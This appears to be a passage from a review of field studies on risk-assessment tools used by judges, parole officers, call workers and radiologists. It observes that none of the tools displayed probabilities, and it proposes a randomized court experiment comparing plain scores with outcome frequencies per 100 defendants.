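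The tools in these field studies showed judges, parole officers and call workers a score or risk category, and showed radiologists a flag or no flag. None gave a probability, so the studies provide almost no evidence on whether better calibrated probabilities lead to better decisions in practice. A court could test this by randomly assigning judges to see either the usual score, such as 4, or how many of every 100 released defendants with that score missed a court date or were arrested again.
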